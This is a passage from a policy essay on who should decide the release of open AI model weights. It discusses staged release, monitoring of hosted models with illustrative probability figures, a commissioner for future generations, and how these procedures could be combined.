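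Choosing the commissioner would be difficult too. González-Ricoy discusses Andrew Dobson's proposal to have environmental activists elect representatives of future generations to reserved seats in parliament. He asks why environmentalists should care more about the future than people who work on schools or poverty do. The problem is worse with AI because defenders and critics of open weights both believe they are protecting later generations. If either side chose the commissioner, she would probably support that side's position.

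### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a few testers, then as a hosted service, and finally, if at all, by publishing the weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists staged release among the controls that developers should use as appropriate.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. They would publish the weights of a model in the green zone, where the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards. They would restrict or stage the release of a model in the yellow zone and suspend the release of one in the red zone. Their example of a staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened a hosted service. It published the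 full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write Tse and colleagues' guide, so this account of the release is the developer's own.

How much the hosted stage reveals depends on how many people use the model and how closely the developer watches. Suppose a dangerous fault shows up in one request in a million. A team that tries 10,000 requests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. A hosted service with 10 million requests a day would produce it about ten times a day. If the developer's monitoring catches one case in a hundred, the chance of noticing the fault within *d* days is:

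1 − 0.99¹⁰ᵈ

This is about 67 percent after 11 days, the time K3 was available only as a hosted service, and about 95 percent after 30. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a few more weeks of hosting can help a lot if someone is watching.

Testing a hosted model can't reveal everything about it, because users can't freely retrain it. Some testers therefore need the weights, and any copy can leak. If 50 organisations each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. A developer that hands out too many copies may make an irreversible release unintentionally.

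A staged release also helps only if the developer is willing to stop. Moonshot had already promised to release K3's weights by a fixed date when UK AISI and CAISI published their results, so bad results could have changed the outcome only if Moonshot had been willing to break that promise.

When staging works, it makes the irreversible step less risky, because by the time the weights are released, the developer knows more about the model and defenders have had time to repair their systems. But the release is just as permanent, and staging doesn't settle who may make it. A developer that has run every possible test still needs someone's permission to release the model. Z.ai alone decided that its evaluations of GLM-5.3 were complete.

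### Combining procedures

| Procedure | Corrects individual error? | Answers to those affected? | Speaks for later people? | Reaches the most permissive developer? | Keeps the choice open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own review | A little | No | No | No | As long as the developer likes |
| Decision by peers | Often | Mostly to other experts | No | Only if it joins | Yes, during a moratorium |
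| EU AI Act | Partly | Within the EU | No | In law, but perhaps not in practice | No approval needed |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Partly | Within the US | No | Not in 2026 | For 45 to 90 days at a time, in emergencies |
| Commissioner like the Welsh one | A little | Indirectly | Yes, but they can't correct her | No | No power to delay |
| Staged release | Yes, if outsiders test | Not by itself | No | Only if it adopts the practice | Yes, until the last step |

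Several of these procedures would work better together. A law could require a hosted stage for any model above some level of capability, let outside testers examine the model during that stage, and let a commissioner for later generations ask for more time. A panel of ordinary citizens, like the one in Cambridge, could hear the testers and the developer before a public authority decided. The parts would offset one another's weaknesses, since the testers have no authority, the citizens lack expertise, and a commissioner alone answers to too few people.

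The most permissive developer would still be a problem if it worked in a country without such a law. Tse and colleagues suggest that websites such as Hugging Face are one of the few remaining places to control access. If a site refused to list a powerful model until outside testers had reported on it, it could influence developers everywhere, because most want a large audience. It could not stop people from sharing the file privately. These sites are also usually run by private companies, which would need their own justification for deciding what the world may download.

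Any combined procedure also needs a rule for what happens if nobody decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may publish unless the government acts, and an order blocking publication expires unless the Secretary renews it. That is a reasonable default for most models, because slow or overworked officials can't keep a useful model private by doing nothing. For a model that might help an amateur make a pathogen, the same delay could lead to a permanent release that nobody had approved. It would be safer to keep such a model's weights private until the authority approves their release, and to require the authority to restate its reasons every few months if it refuses.
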